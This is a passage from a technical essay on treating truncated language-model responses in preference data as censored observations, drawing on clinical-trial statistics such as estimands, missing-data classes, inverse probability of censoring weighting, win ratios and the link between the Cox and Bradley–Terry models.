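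If both responses have the same cap and t* equals that cap, comparing them at t* is the same as the while-on-treatment comparison. A common length is more useful when the caps differ, say because one company's model stopped at 512 tokens and another's at 1,024. *Robust evaluation of treatment effects in longitudinal studies with truncation by death* (Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2025) addresses the same problem in trials. If an analyst uses each patient's last measurement before an intercurrent event, the two groups may be measured at different times. The treatment can then seem to affect the outcome when it affects only the timing of the events.

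Baklicharov and colleagues address this by comparing a treated and an untreated patient at the last time before either had an intercurrent event. For responses that hit caps of 512 and 1,024 tokens, that means comparing the first 512 tokens of each. They acknowledge that some selection bias can remain, though it was small in their simulations. Text adds another problem, because an answer planned for 1,000 tokens may still be setting out the question at token 512.

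### How much the choice can change a score

Suppose a terse model and a wordy one answer the same 100 prompts under the same length cap. On 60 prompts both finish, and each model wins 30. On the other 40, only the wordy model hits the cap. Raters who see its cut-off answers prefer the terse answer in 30 of those pairs, but they would have preferred it in only 12 if the wordy answer had been complete. The terse model's Bradley–Terry score lead is the log-odds that it wins.

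| Strategy | Terse model's wins | Its score lead |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 70 of 100 | +0.85 |
| Treatment policy | 60 of 100 | +0.41 |
| Principal stratum | 30 of 60 | 0 |
| Hypothetical | 42 of 100 | −0.32 |

The terse model is ahead under two strategies, tied under one and behind under the last. The as-delivered win rate of 60% is 18 percentage points too high as an estimate of what would happen without a cap, but it is an unbiased estimate of what users with that cap would prefer, assuming that the prompts and raters are representative.

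### Choosing an estimand for a product or a dataset

Hernán and colleagues think ICH is wrong to list intercurrent events before fully specifying the treatments and outcomes. They would first write the protocol of the trial that would answer the question. For preference data, the developer would write down which prompts the product will receive, how long its responses can be, and whether users can ask it to continue.

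If the product has a hard output limit, the treatment policy and composite strategies are the natural choices. Treatment policy suits a chatbot, because most of an explanation is often better than none. The composite strategy suits output that another program has to read, because one missing bracket can make the whole response unusable.

If the product has no practical limit, the developer should estimate the hypothetical verdict, with the cap lifted. ICH cautions that using data collected under other conditions to answer hypothetical questions requires strong assumptions, so raising the cap and collecting finished responses would be safer. ICH accepts treatment policy as a fallback when a more relevant estimand can't be estimated reliably, but recommends also presenting the more relevant one, with its limitations. It also warns against letting the available data determine the question. A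 developer who deletes unfinished pairs for convenience has chosen the principal stratum estimand, perhaps unintentionally.

Choosing what to estimate is harder for a dataset that others will reuse, because its publisher doesn't know what they will build. Medical researchers who pool old trials have a similar problem. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), many analyses described as "intention-to-treat", which should use every patient's outcome, came from trials that stopped following patients after an intercurrent event. Some of these analyses may have accidentally estimated a hypothetical effect. ICH says that combining trials without specifying an estimand could be misleading, and the same is presumably true of merging preference datasets with different length caps.

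The publisher can at least save each response's length cap and stop reason, along with the instructions to raters. If the raters judged responses as delivered, users can keep all the verdicts for the treatment-policy estimand, relabel pairs with one unfinished response for the composite estimand, or keep only the pairs in which both responses finished. They can't recover the hypothetical verdict from these records, because no rater saw the cut-off responses completed.

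Treating truncated responses as censored is unnecessary when the product and the data have the same cap, because users only ever see the cut text. If B prints nothing, a user has every reason to prefer A, and a reward model should learn that preference.

But the caps may not match, since a company can raise its product's limit after collecting the data. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, B would finish and give the right totals, yet training on the old verdict would still make the reward model prefer A. The opposite mismatch is just as harmful, because if raters read B in full and the product then stops it at 512 tokens, the reward model will favour a program that prints nothing. If the future cap is unknown, it is better to collect long responses, because a developer can shorten them later and ask raters to judge them again.

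## When being cut off carries information about quality

To estimate which response would have won without a length cap, a developer has to assume something about the missing text. The simplest assumption is that cut-off responses would have turned out like finished ones. Medical researchers have learned to distrust the same assumption about patients who leave a trial, because people often leave when they are getting worse or when they feel well enough to stop.

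*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a lung cancer trial in which 13% of the patients assigned to the control drug never received it, compared with 1.2% of those assigned to the new drug. Patients knew which drug they had been assigned, and most of the untreated controls withdrew within five weeks. If healthier patients were more likely to leave the control group to look for a better treatment, the results from those who stayed would make the control drug look worse than it was. The difference in numbers doesn't prove that this happened, and it could have happened even with equal numbers, since patients in the two groups can leave for different reasons.

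### Reasons for missing data

As before, let T be the time of the event and C the time observation stops. Censoring is *independent* if C carries no information about T, as when a trial closes on a date the researchers chose in advance. It is *covariate-dependent* if C and T are related only through things the researchers recorded. For example, older patients may die sooner and miss more appointments, but among patients of the same age, a missed appointment may be unrelated to survival. Censoring is *informative* if C and T remain related after the researchers account for everything they recorded.

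Oodally and colleagues match these to three classes of missing data, which grew out of Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Suppose a trial mails patients a monthly quality-of-life questionnaire, and some questionnaires never come back. If the post office lost them, the scores are *missing completely at random*. If patients with a low score one month are less likely to reply the next, and the earlier score fully accounts for the pattern, the scores are *missing at random*. If patients don't reply because they feel too ill that month, the scores are *missing not at random*, because whether a score is missing depends on the score itself.

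The name of the middle class is misleading, since such data can be missing for very systematic reasons. The definition only requires that the probability of the observed gaps "is the same for all possible values of the missing data", in Rubin's words, which Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, quote in full. In symbols,

P(gaps | observed data, missing data) = P(gaps | observed data).

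The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes a blood pressure trial in which data went missing for a systematic reason. The protocol moved patients out of the main phase if their diastolic pressure exceeded 110 mmHg at the four-week or eight-week visit. This removed 39 of 218 patients on one drug and 55 of 211 on the other, and those patients clearly differed from the ones who remained. The removed patients' later readings were still missing at random, because the data included the reading that triggered each removal.

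Gasparini, Crowther and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout*, simulated a similar rule for 50 patients. Patients left once their outcome rose above five. Ignoring this dropout gave an estimated improvement of 0.64 per unit of time in the treated group, when the true figure was 1. They class the missing outcomes as missing not at random. The two rules are so alike that the classification must depend on whether the analyst has the measurement that crossed the threshold.

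### Different explanations for the same data

Researchers usually can't tell from the data whether cutoffs depend on how the responses would have continued. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 responses and users press "stop" on 40 of them at 100 tokens. Of the other 60, half finish at 200 tokens and half at 300. Three different explanations fit these data perfectly. If users stopped responses regardless of how long they would have been, 20 of the 40 would have finished at 200 tokens, as would half of all the responses. If users stopped only responses that would have reached 300 tokens, the share finishing at 200 would have been 30%. If they stopped only the shorter ones, it would have been 70%.

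Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved a general version of this. The paper is about animals that can die from several causes, where death from one cause prevents us from seeing when the others would have killed the animal. Censoring works the same way, with the end of observation as one of the causes. Tsiatis showed that for any relationship between the times, a model with independent times produces exactly the same observations, so a good fit is no evidence that censoring is independent.

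The error can be large even with unlimited data. In Tsiatis's example, the chance that cause 1 has not yet struck by age t₁ and cause 2 has not struck by age t₂ is

exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ controls how closely the two times are related. With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, an animal exposed only to the first cause would have a 37% chance of surviving to age 10. A flawless calculation that assumes independence gives 14%.

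Covariates sometimes make it possible to recover the relationship between the event time and the censoring time. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions for this in models where a covariate multiplies the risk of the event or stretches the time until it happens. The analyst then has to defend the form of the model instead of an assumption about the relationship.

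A fixed length cap avoids Tsiatis's problem for lengths below the cap, because C is the same for every response and so can't be related to how long a response would have been. When a user presses "stop", the cutoff could easily be related to that length.

### Giving complete cases more weight

If censoring depends only on recorded characteristics, researchers can correct for it by giving more weight to complete cases of the kinds that censoring tends to remove. This is *inverse probability of censoring weighting* (IPCW). With Δ equal to 1 for a complete case and 0 for a censored one, V for the outcome and X for the recorded characteristics, the estimated mean over n cases is

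(1/n) Σ Δᵢ Vᵢ / P(Δᵢ = 1 | Xᵢ).

A patient with a 25% chance of being observed to the end gets a weight of four because she represents herself and three similar patients whose outcomes are missing. For a trial with several visits, *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* calculates the weight by multiplying the inverse chances of remaining at each visit. If 10% of similar patients leave at each of three visits, the weight is 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

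The choice of X matters a great deal. *Informative Censoring* gives an example of 100 COVID-19 patients, 80 of whom leave hospital alive before day 30, so each of the remaining 20 counts as five. But patients who are still in hospital after a month are probably much sicker than those who went home. Unless the weights account for this difference, the calculation uses the 20 who stayed to represent the 80 who recovered enough to leave.

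*Prediction meets causal inference* lists three assumptions behind the method. *Exchangeability* means that complete and censored cases with the same X would have had similar outcomes. *Consistency* means that the complete cases have the same outcomes they would have had in a study without censoring. *Positivity* means that P(Δ = 1 | X) is above zero for every kind of case, so that each kind includes some complete cases to take the extra weight. If the probability is positive but tiny, a few cases get enormous weights. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* warns that extreme weights can bias the results.

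*Real-World Direct Medical Costs and Clinical Outcomes of Immunotherapy and Targeted Therapy*, the melanoma study mentioned earlier, shows the effect of shrinking probabilities. The unadjusted mean includes the partial costs of censored patients, while the IPCW mean is a reweighted average of the complete cases, which include patients who died within the period.

| Months since diagnosis | Chance of remaining uncensored | Unadjusted mean | Complete-case mean | IPCW mean |
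|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.735 | €70,879 | €65,671 | €66,466 |
| 48 | 0.323 | €101,467 | €93,178 | €106,481 |
| 60 | 0.113 | €107,647 | €80,079 | €99,110 |

A patient with complete follow-up counts about three times in the weighted mean at 48 months and almost nine times at 60 months. The weighted mean at 60 months is lower than at 48 months. Total costs can't fall over time, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The researchers chose not to interpret either estimate because more than half the patients had been censored by then.

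The study also found informative censoring among the many patients who were censored simply because data collection ended in April 2026. Censoring for this reason is usually uninformative, but here it mainly affected people diagnosed recently, who started expensive drugs sooner. The estimated cost of the first 24 months rose from €48,422 for patients diagnosed in 2019–2021 to €89,507 for those diagnosed in 2024–2025.

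To test whether censoring depended on costs, the researchers compared two versions of IPCW, one of which also uses censored patients' costs up to censoring. In 400 simulations with independent censoring, the two versions never differed as much as they did in the real data. Other ways of adjusting for censoring raised the 24-month estimate from €66,466 to as much as €77,901. Preference data collected over several years could have a similar problem if newer models write both longer and better responses, because the cap would then remove the endings of the better ones.

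### Modelling why patients leave

When the missing values themselves affect who drops out, researchers need to model the outcome and the dropout together. Three kinds of joint model are common. Let Y be a patient's scores, both observed and unobserved, and let D be the time of dropout.

A *selection model* describes the scores and then how they affect dropout: f(Y) × f(D | Y). In *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Leurent, Gomes and colleagues (2018) give an example in which each fall of 0.1 in quality of life doubles the chance that the score is missing.

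A *pattern-mixture model* reverses the order. It groups patients by when they left and describes the scores in each group: f(D) × f(Y | D). For example, patients with missing data might have a quality of life 0.1 lower than the others. Leurent and colleagues prefer this approach for testing how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions, because a doctor can more easily judge whether 0.1 is plausible than guess how a score changes the odds of dropping out.

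In a *shared-parameter model*, an unobserved trait b, such as frailty, affects both the scores and the dropout. The model is f(Y | b) × f(D | b), averaged over the possible values of b. Among patients with the same b, dropout is unrelated to the scores.

In *Handling informative dropout in longitudinal analysis of health-related quality of life*, Cuer, Mollevi and colleagues (2020) fitted all three to the same data from PRODIGE 5/ACCORD 17, a trial of two drug combinations given with radiotherapy for advanced oesophageal cancer. Its 267 patients were asked to fill in questionnaires at eight visits over three years. Of the 252 who gave at least one usable answer about their overall quality of life, only 12 gave one at the last visit.

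The table gives the estimated change per month in the control group, on scales from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better on the first two scales and worse on the fatigue scale. The standard model assumes that scores are missing at random.

| Model | Overall quality of life | Physical functioning | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.51 | −0.16 | −0.51 |
| Selection | +0.51 | +1.43 | −2.48 |
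| Pattern-mixture | −0.63 | −2.65 | +3.16 |
| Shared-parameter | +0.48 | −0.39 | −0.40 |

The selection model implies that physical functioning improves by about 52 points over 36 months, and the pattern-mixture model implies that it falls by about 95. Neither estimate is believable. The selection model implies an improvement because, in the fitted model, patients were more likely to leave when their unseen physical functioning was *better*. Cuer and colleagues suspect that this comes from the model's assumption that the full set of scores follows a normal distribution.

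The pattern-mixture model extended each group's trend in a straight line. Physical functioning fell by 6.5 points a month in the group that left earliest, whose members gave at most three scores each. At that rate, it would fall by 235 points in three years, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

Cuer and colleagues favour the shared-parameter model, in which a physical functioning score 10 points lower was associated with a 16% higher risk of dropping out. This is at least the expected direction. The model's results were also close to those of the standard model, but both models could still be wrong about the unobserved scores.

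The difference between the two treatments was not significant under any of the four models. Patients left both groups at similar rates, so errors about those who left may have partly cancelled out in the comparison. Such errors are often less likely to cancel out in preference data, because the wordier model tends to produce most of the cut-off responses.

### Why a fixed cap leaves text missing at random

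A cap of 512 tokens cuts off a response exactly when its first 512 tokens contain no end token. The visible text therefore determines whether the response is cut off, however good or bad the rest would have been. The rest of the text is missing at random under Rubin's definition.

Seaman and colleagues distinguish a version of the definition that concerns only the dataset in hand from a stricter one that must hold for every dataset the process could have produced. The cap satisfies both because its rule is the same for any text. If the cap also covers the prompt, the rule depends on the prompt's length too, which is also recorded.

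Only responses long enough to reach the cap lose text, so the text is not missing *completely* at random, even though the position of the cap is independent of everything.

Rubin showed that when data are missing at random, an analyst using likelihood methods can ignore the process that caused the gaps, as long as its parameters are separate from those of the data. They are separate here because a developer picks the cap. If the developer is training a model to imitate the responses, the visible part of a cut-off response is therefore good training data, since each token is a fair example of what the original model would write after the tokens before it. It is no longer good training data if software adds an end token at the cut, because the model would learn to stop mid-sentence.

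The argument requires the analyst to use the text. The National Research Council notes that the missing-at-random assumption depends on which variables are in the analysis. If a developer keeps only the prompt type and a quality score for the visible part, two responses with the same record may have quite different prospects, and the one with worse prospects may also be the one that ran long. Therefore, even when a fixed cap leaves the text missing at random, replacing the text with a running total of its value can produce the induced informative censoring described earlier.

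Nor does "missing at random" mean that cut-off responses are as good as finished ones. The patients who left the blood pressure trial had higher blood pressure. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments by Jiang and colleagues, responses that were still running late in the budget were often more likely to finish wrong than right. The National Research Council gives a simple formula for the error from dropping such cases:

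bias = (mean of complete cases − mean of incomplete cases) × share incomplete.

If a model's finished responses average 7 out of 10, and the 20% that hit the cap would have averaged 5, then dropping the truncated responses overstates the model's average quality by 0.4 points. If the competing model never hits the cap, the comparison is biased by the same 0.4 points in the first model's favor.

### Why weighting can't recover the long responses

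When data are missing at random, analysts usually predict what happened to someone who left by looking at people with the same history who stayed. In the blood pressure trial, if every clinic followed the protocol, nobody with a reading of 115 stayed, so an analyst would have to extrapolate from patients with readings of 105 or 109. A fixed cap causes the same problem because every response that reached 512 tokens without an end token was cut off, leaving no completed response with the same history to learn from.

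A fixed token cap violates the positivity assumption of inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW). Under a cap of 512 tokens, a response that needs 300 is certain to finish, so its weight is 1. A response that needs 700 has no chance of finishing, so its weight would be 1 divided by 0. The finished responses all have equal weights, and averaging them gives the complete-case mean. Versions of IPCW for comparing pairs have the same problem.

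Software can produce weights that look reasonable, so a developer might not notice the problem. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and 100 coding tasks under a fixed length cap. It finishes 90 of the factual answers, which average 6 out of 10 for quality, and 30 of the coding answers, which average 8. The finished responses average 6.5 overall. If the developer estimates the chance of finishing from the type of prompt, each finished factual answer gets a weight of 1.11 and each finished coding answer a weight of 3.33, so the weighted mean is 7.0.

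Suppose the developer lifts the cap so that every response finishes. The 10 remaining factual answers also average 6, but the 70 remaining coding answers average only 5, because the model struggled with the harder tasks. The true mean is then 5.95. Weighting has almost doubled the error, from 0.55 to 1.05, because it used short answers to easy coding tasks to represent long answers to hard ones. Positivity failed for the coding answers that were too long for the cap, although it seemed to hold because both types of prompt had finished responses.

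A cap on the combined length of the prompt and response is slightly less of a problem. A response of 700 tokens might fit after a short prompt but not after a long one, so the developer will see some responses of that length complete. Using them to represent the truncated ones requires assuming that prompt length doesn't affect quality among responses of the same length. For any single prompt, the cap still sets a maximum response length, and positivity fails for longer responses.

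Selection, pattern-mixture and shared-parameter models can all give estimates for the responses that weighting can't account for. Those estimates come from the models' assumptions about text beyond the cap, just as the fall of 235 points came from assuming a straight line. With capped data alone, an analyst can at most try a range of assumptions and see whether the ranking of the models being compared changes.

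### Stop buttons, skipped pairs and busy servers

Informative dropout is a better analogy when a person decides where the response stops. A user may press "stop" because the answer has gone wrong, or because its second paragraph already solved the problem. Unseen text can't influence this decision, but the user's opinion, which the text doesn't record, can influence both the decision and the verdict she would have given at the end. An expert may stop an answer at the first false statement, while a beginner reads the same answer to the end and likes it. The missing verdicts are then missing not at random, and expertise is the shared random effect b in a shared-parameter model.

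Positivity is less of a problem here than under a cap, because some users will read to the end of almost any kind of response. But those users may judge responses differently from the users who stopped. The developer can have the model complete a stopped response and show it to somebody else, but this won't show how the first user would have judged it.

Raters who skip long pairs leave a different gap, because both responses may be complete and only the verdict is missing. If raters skip pairs only because of length, the verdicts are missing at random, and the developer can give extra weight to the long pairs that were judged. But skipping may also depend on what the verdict would have been.

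Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 long pairs, but its advantage only becomes clear near the end. If raters give up on half of those 60 pairs and judge all of the other 40, the longer response wins 30 of the 70 recorded comparisons, or 43%. If they instead skipped half of each kind of pair, it would still win 60%. We can't distinguish these cases from the recorded verdicts alone, and even a count of skipped pairs would not show which response the raters would have preferred.

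Some caps vary with how busy the servers are. Suppose a company allows 1,024 tokens at quiet times and 512 at busy times, and generates half of its responses under each cap. If the same kinds of prompt arrive at both times, weighting can correct for the lower cap. A response that needs 700 tokens has a 50% chance of finishing, so each finished one gets a weight of two to represent a similar response that the lower cap stopped. Positivity holds up to 1,024 tokens.

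But busy times may be office hours, when more people ask for code, and long responses also add to the load. The cap would tend to be low just when the model had more to write. If the company records the prompt, time and cap for each response, it can at least compare similar prompts from quiet and busy periods. Without those records, it can't separate the effects of low caps from those of difficult prompts, and the weighting will substitute casual evening questions for daytime programming requests.

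## Comparing pairs of censored outcomes in biostatistics

Medical statisticians often compare patients in pairs, much as raters compare responses. They form every possible pair with one patient from each group of a trial, and ask which patient in each pair did better. If a patient left the trial early, some of these comparisons have no clear winner. The most widely used model of survival times gives the same formula for the outcome of a pair as the Bradley–Terry model, so the medical results may seem to apply directly to preference data.

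### Which pairs have a winner

Suppose a trial follows patients for up to five years and compares them on survival. Under the basic rule, which Gehan proposed in 1965, a pair has a winner only if we know which patient died first. To know that, we must have seen one patient die while the other was still under observation.

| Pair | Treated patient | Control patient | Result for the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
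| 1 | Left the study alive after 4 years | Died after 2 years | Win |
| 2 | Died after 1 year | Left the study alive after 3 years | Loss |
| 3 | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 5 years | Tie |
| 4 | Left the study alive after 1 year | Died after 3 years | Undecidable |

Pairs 1 and 2 each have a winner even though they include a censored patient. Pair 4 is undecidable because the treated patient might have died a year after leaving or lived another twenty. Pair 3 is a tie only if we are comparing who does better over five years, and is undecidable if we are comparing who lives longer.

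*Generalized pairwise comparisons*, which Buyse developed in 2010, extend this to several outcomes. As Herkner, Posch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison of primary analysis strategies of randomized controlled trials with multiple endpoints*, the analyst compares every treated patient with every control patient on the most important outcome, such as death. If that doesn't separate them, the analyst moves on to the next outcome, such as admission to hospital. Two common summaries are

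net benefit = (wins − losses) / all pairs

win ratio = wins / losses.

If 100 pairs give 40 wins, 20 losses, 10 ties and 30 undecidable pairs, the net benefit is 0.2 and the win ratio is 2. But the true win ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 (40/50), if the treated patients would have lost all 30 undecidable pairs, to 3.5 (70/20), if they would have won them all.

Péron and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier estimator to split undecidable pairs instead of discarding them. Suppose the estimated survival in the treated group is 90% after one year and 72% after three. A treated patient who was alive at one year has a 0.72/0.90 = 80% chance of being alive at three, so pair 4 counts as 0.8 of a win and 0.2 of a loss.

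This works badly if many patients outlive the study. *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2016) describes an early version by Efron that treats the last observation in each group as a death, even if that patient was alive. If 90% of each group is still alive at the end, 81% of the pairs consist of two survivors, and Efron's method counts all of them in favor of the group containing the patient with the longest follow-up.

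The *concordance index* uses pairs to evaluate predictions instead of treatments. It is the share of pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Analysts usually leave out pairs that can't be ordered under Gehan's rule. Developers calculate a reward model's accuracy in nearly the same way, as the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

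### Why longer follow-up can change the result

Take the earlier example of surgery that is risky at first but helps the patients who survive it. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the surgical patient dies first in ten during the first month, and the other patient dies first in five. After five years, those numbers have risen to 20 and 40. The win ratio for surgery is 0.5 if the study ends after a month and 2 if it ends after five years.

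With several outcomes, the win ratio can change with the length of follow-up even if the treatment's effect on each outcome is constant. In HF-ACTION, a trial of exercise for heart failure, about 16–17% of patients died and 63–65% were hospitalized at least once. Early in such a trial, hospital admissions decide most pairs. Deaths decide more pairs as time passes, so a treatment that prevents deaths but not admissions will look better with longer follow-up.

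Different pairs are under observation for different periods, so the ordinary win ratio depends on when patients left the study as well as on how well the treatment works. Fang and Li (2026) describe this problem in *Making Censored Pairs Count*, citing a 2016 paper by Oakes among others. Their remedy is to fix a horizon, such as three years, and define every win, loss and tie by what happens before it, so the estimand depends on the horizon chosen.

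The concordance index has a similar problem, because the pairs decided early tend to be the easy ones to rank. Suppose half of the pairs in a study match a patient whose death rate is 0.4 per year with one whose rate is 0.1, and the other half match rates of 0.1 and 0.05. If these rates are constant, the higher-risk patient dies first in 80% of the pairs with a large difference and 67% of the pairs with a small one, so a perfect ranking of the risks has a concordance of 0.73. But after one year, a death has decided 39% of the pairs with a large difference and only 14% of the others, so the concordance among the decided pairs is 0.77.

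The index also falls over time if the predictor loses its power. Brentnall and Cuzick simulated this for 20,000 people whose risks became more alike the longer they survived. Observation stopped for everyone at the same time, chosen so that 20%, 50% or 90% had not yet had the event. The usual index substantially overestimated the true one when at least half the people were censored. The error was larger with heavier censoring and when the risks converged faster.

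This simulation is the closest medical parallel to a single length cap for all responses. The decided pairs all came from the period in which the predictor worked best, which caused bias even though there was no informative dropout and everyone had the same follow-up.

Brentnall and Cuzick also analysed 1,125 women with breast cancer, 87% of whom had no observed distant recurrence. They tested how well Ki67, a marker of how fast tumour cells are dividing, predicted recurrence. The usual index was 0.644, but the estimate was 0.552, not much better than chance, in a model that allowed the marker's effect to fade. Most of that difference depends on the model's assumptions about what happens after observation ends, although the data gave some evidence that the effect was fading.

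### Weighting a pair

Inverse probability of censoring weighting can be applied to pairs as well as to single patients. The trial records a win for the treated patient only if both patients are still under observation when the control patient dies. If that death happens at time s, the weight is

1 / [G_t(s) × G_c(s)],

where G_t(s) and G_c(s) are the probabilities that a treated and a control patient have not been censored by time s. If these are 80% and 50%, the trial would record only 40% of such wins, so each recorded one counts as 2.5. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An IPCW adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials Incorporating Equivalence Margins*, prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of winning before a fixed horizon, if censoring is independent and the probabilities are known. The analyst doesn't need to see both patients' full outcomes, since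 the first death settles the pair.

The method was tested on simulated trials with three types of event. In one scenario, the treatment began to help only after a delay. Without weights, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win ratio in 93.4% of trials with 100 patients per group, but in only 88.6% of trials with 400 per group. Coverage was lower in the larger trials because their intervals were narrower but centred on a slightly wrong value.

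With 400 patients per group and the longer of two horizons, weighting raised the chance of detecting the delayed benefit from 63.9% to 79.4%. When the treatment reduced the risk by a constant factor, weighting barely changed the detection rate, from 92.8% to 93.1%.

Weighting couldn't have helped in Brentnall and Cuzick's simulation with a common end date. Nobody dropped out before that date, so every decided pair had a weight of 1. Every finished response also has a weight of 1 under a uniform length cap.

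### Unequal dropout and hidden ties

Pairwise methods work less well when more patients are censored in one group than in the other. Liu, Barnhart and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and Inference of the Win Ratio for Two Hierarchical Endpoints*, simulated trials that compared patients on survival and then on a second measure, such as quality of life. The table shows their results for trials with 1,000 patients per group and two equally good treatments, where 20% of one group and 60% of the other were censored. Every patient who reached the end of the trial had a second measurement.

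| Method | Average error in the win ratio | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Counting undecidable pairs as ties | 8% | 76% |
| IPCW, as implemented in the WINS software | 8% | 77% |
| Multiple imputation | 21% | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.1% | 95% |

Multiple imputation uses a statistical model to fill in the missing values many times, then averages the results. Liu and colleagues think it failed because the model assumed the wrong distribution of times. IPCW's failure is more surprising because its weights can differ between groups. The cause may be how the software handles the second outcome. Cui and colleagues point out that an earlier IPCW formula gave incorrect weights to lower-priority outcomes.

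Liu and colleagues' method puts both outcomes on one scale. It scores patients who die before the horizon by their time of death and gives survivors higher scores that depend on the second measure. It then uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator to account for censored scores. The method still requires that patients who leave a group are like those who stay in it.

The choice of method changed the result in ISCHEMIA, a trial of 5,179 heart patients that compared an early invasive strategy with medical therapy alone. Follow-up ended before four years for 63% of the patients. Simple counting gave a win ratio of 1.00, or no difference, while Liu and colleagues' method gave 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.49). When they assumed that all censored patients in the invasive group survived and all those in the other group died the day after censoring, the estimate rose to 1.68. The reverse assumption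 gave 0.91. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the censored patients' unobserved outcomes.

Unequal dropout can also make a useless treatment look effective. Van Eijk and Lu (2026), in *Comparing Missing Data Strategies for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons in Randomized Clinical Trials*, simulated trials in ALS, a fatal disease that gradually destroys muscle control. The trials compared patients on survival and then on physical function. The ten real ALS trials they list used five different ways of handling missing data.

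All seven strategies tested had the intended false-positive rate of 2.5% when the two groups lost patients equally. When losses were unequal, the rate reached 37.8% for some strategies. One mistake was to use each patient's last recorded decline in function. ALS gets steadily worse, so a patient who leaves early has had less time to decline and appears healthier than one who stays.

The only strategy that consistently kept the false-positive rate near 2.5% compared each pair at the last visit that both patients attended. This is similar to comparing two responses at a common length. The strategy is fair when the treatments are equally good at every visit, because it doesn't matter which visit the analyst uses. It can still give the wrong result for a treatment whose benefits come later. All seven strategies became less precise and more biased as more data went missing from trials of effective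 treatments.

Fang and Li deal with a different loss of information. Suppose the horizon is three years. A control patient goes into hospital at ten months and leaves the study alive at twenty months, while the treated patient stays out of hospital for longer. The treated patient has won on hospital admissions, but that comparison counts only if both patients survive for three years. Because nobody knows whether the control patient survived that long, ordinary IPCW gives the pair no weight. Fang and Li call this a *censoring-induced tie*.

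They weight such a pair by the estimated probability that both patients would have survived to the horizon. If the treated patient is known to have survived and the control patient had an estimated 90% chance of surviving, the hospital comparison gets 0.9 times the weight of a fully observed one. The usual correction for censoring still applies up to the time of the hospital admission. In simulations with 80% censoring and a three-year horizon, the variance of ordinary IPCW was 2.65 to 2.90 times that of the new method.

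The gain in real data was smaller. In HF-ACTION, the ordinary method's estimated variance was 0.94 times that of the new method at one year and 1.69 times at four years. At four years, the ordinary method estimated a win ratio of 1.13 and the new method estimated 1.05, and neither differed significantly from 1. The new method also needs a model of how death and hospital admission are related. When Fang and Li used a wrong model in one of the heavily censored simulations, the average error in the net benefit rose from 3.1% to 9.1%. A wrong model of censoring can bias both methods.

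### The Cox model and the Bradley–Terry model

The *hazard* is the rate at which an event happens among those who haven't yet had it. In the Cox proportional hazards model, the hazard at time t for a patient with characteristics x is

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · e^f(x).

All patients share the baseline hazard λ₀(t), which can rise and fall over time. The score f(x) multiplies it by a factor that is constant over time, so if one patient's hazard is twice another's in the first month, it is also twice the other's in the tenth year.

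Suppose A and B are both still under observation, and exactly one of them has the event at time t. The probability that it is A is A's share of the combined hazard:

λ₀(t)e^f(A) / [λ₀(t)e^f(A) + λ₀(t)e^f(B)] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f(A) − f(B)))) = σ(f(A) − f(B)).

The baseline cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with f in place of the score r. The Cox model is fitted by multiplying one such term for each event, with everyone still at risk in the denominator. The product is called the *partial likelihood*. If A has the event first, then B, then C, it is

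e^f(A) / [e^f(A) + e^f(B) + e^f(C)] × e^f(B) / [e^f(B) + e^f(C)].

The *Plackett–Luce* model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of three or more items, gives the same product. A person who ranks A above B above C first chooses A from all three, then B from the remaining two. In *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, Allison and Christakis (1994) used this identity to analyse rankings with ordinary survival software by entering each item's rank as its event time.

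Censoring here means that a ranking is incomplete. If someone ranks only the best three of six items, the likelihood has three terms. A survival study of six patients that ended after the third death would have the same likelihood. If a rater picks only the best of four responses, the likelihood has just the first term.

*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) extends the connection to language models. Either a reward model's score or the log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities in DPO can replace f. Nagpal assumes that each response has a *utility*, a number that determines the ranking, and that we see only the order of these numbers.

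The direction of the ranking is easy to get wrong. A high score f in the Cox model means that the event tends to come early, and the earliest event ranks first. This suits a race or a program's running time, where finishing early is good. If the event is death, the patient who dies later wins. The probability that A outlives B is σ(f(B) − f(A)), so the Bradley–Terry score is −f. Nagpal writes that the response with the higher utility wins, but the partial likelihood in the paper ranks the smallest utility first. That suits running times, which Nagpal gives as an example, but a five-point quality rating needs the opposite sign.

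Reversing the ranking of a pair only changes the sign of the scores, but Allison and Christakis warn that reversing a longer ranking changes the model. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, A beats C 80% of the time, and B and C are equal. If a rater chooses the best response first, the model gives A a 67% chance of ranking first. If the rater eliminates the worst response first, A's chance is 71%, even though the probabilities for each pair are the same.

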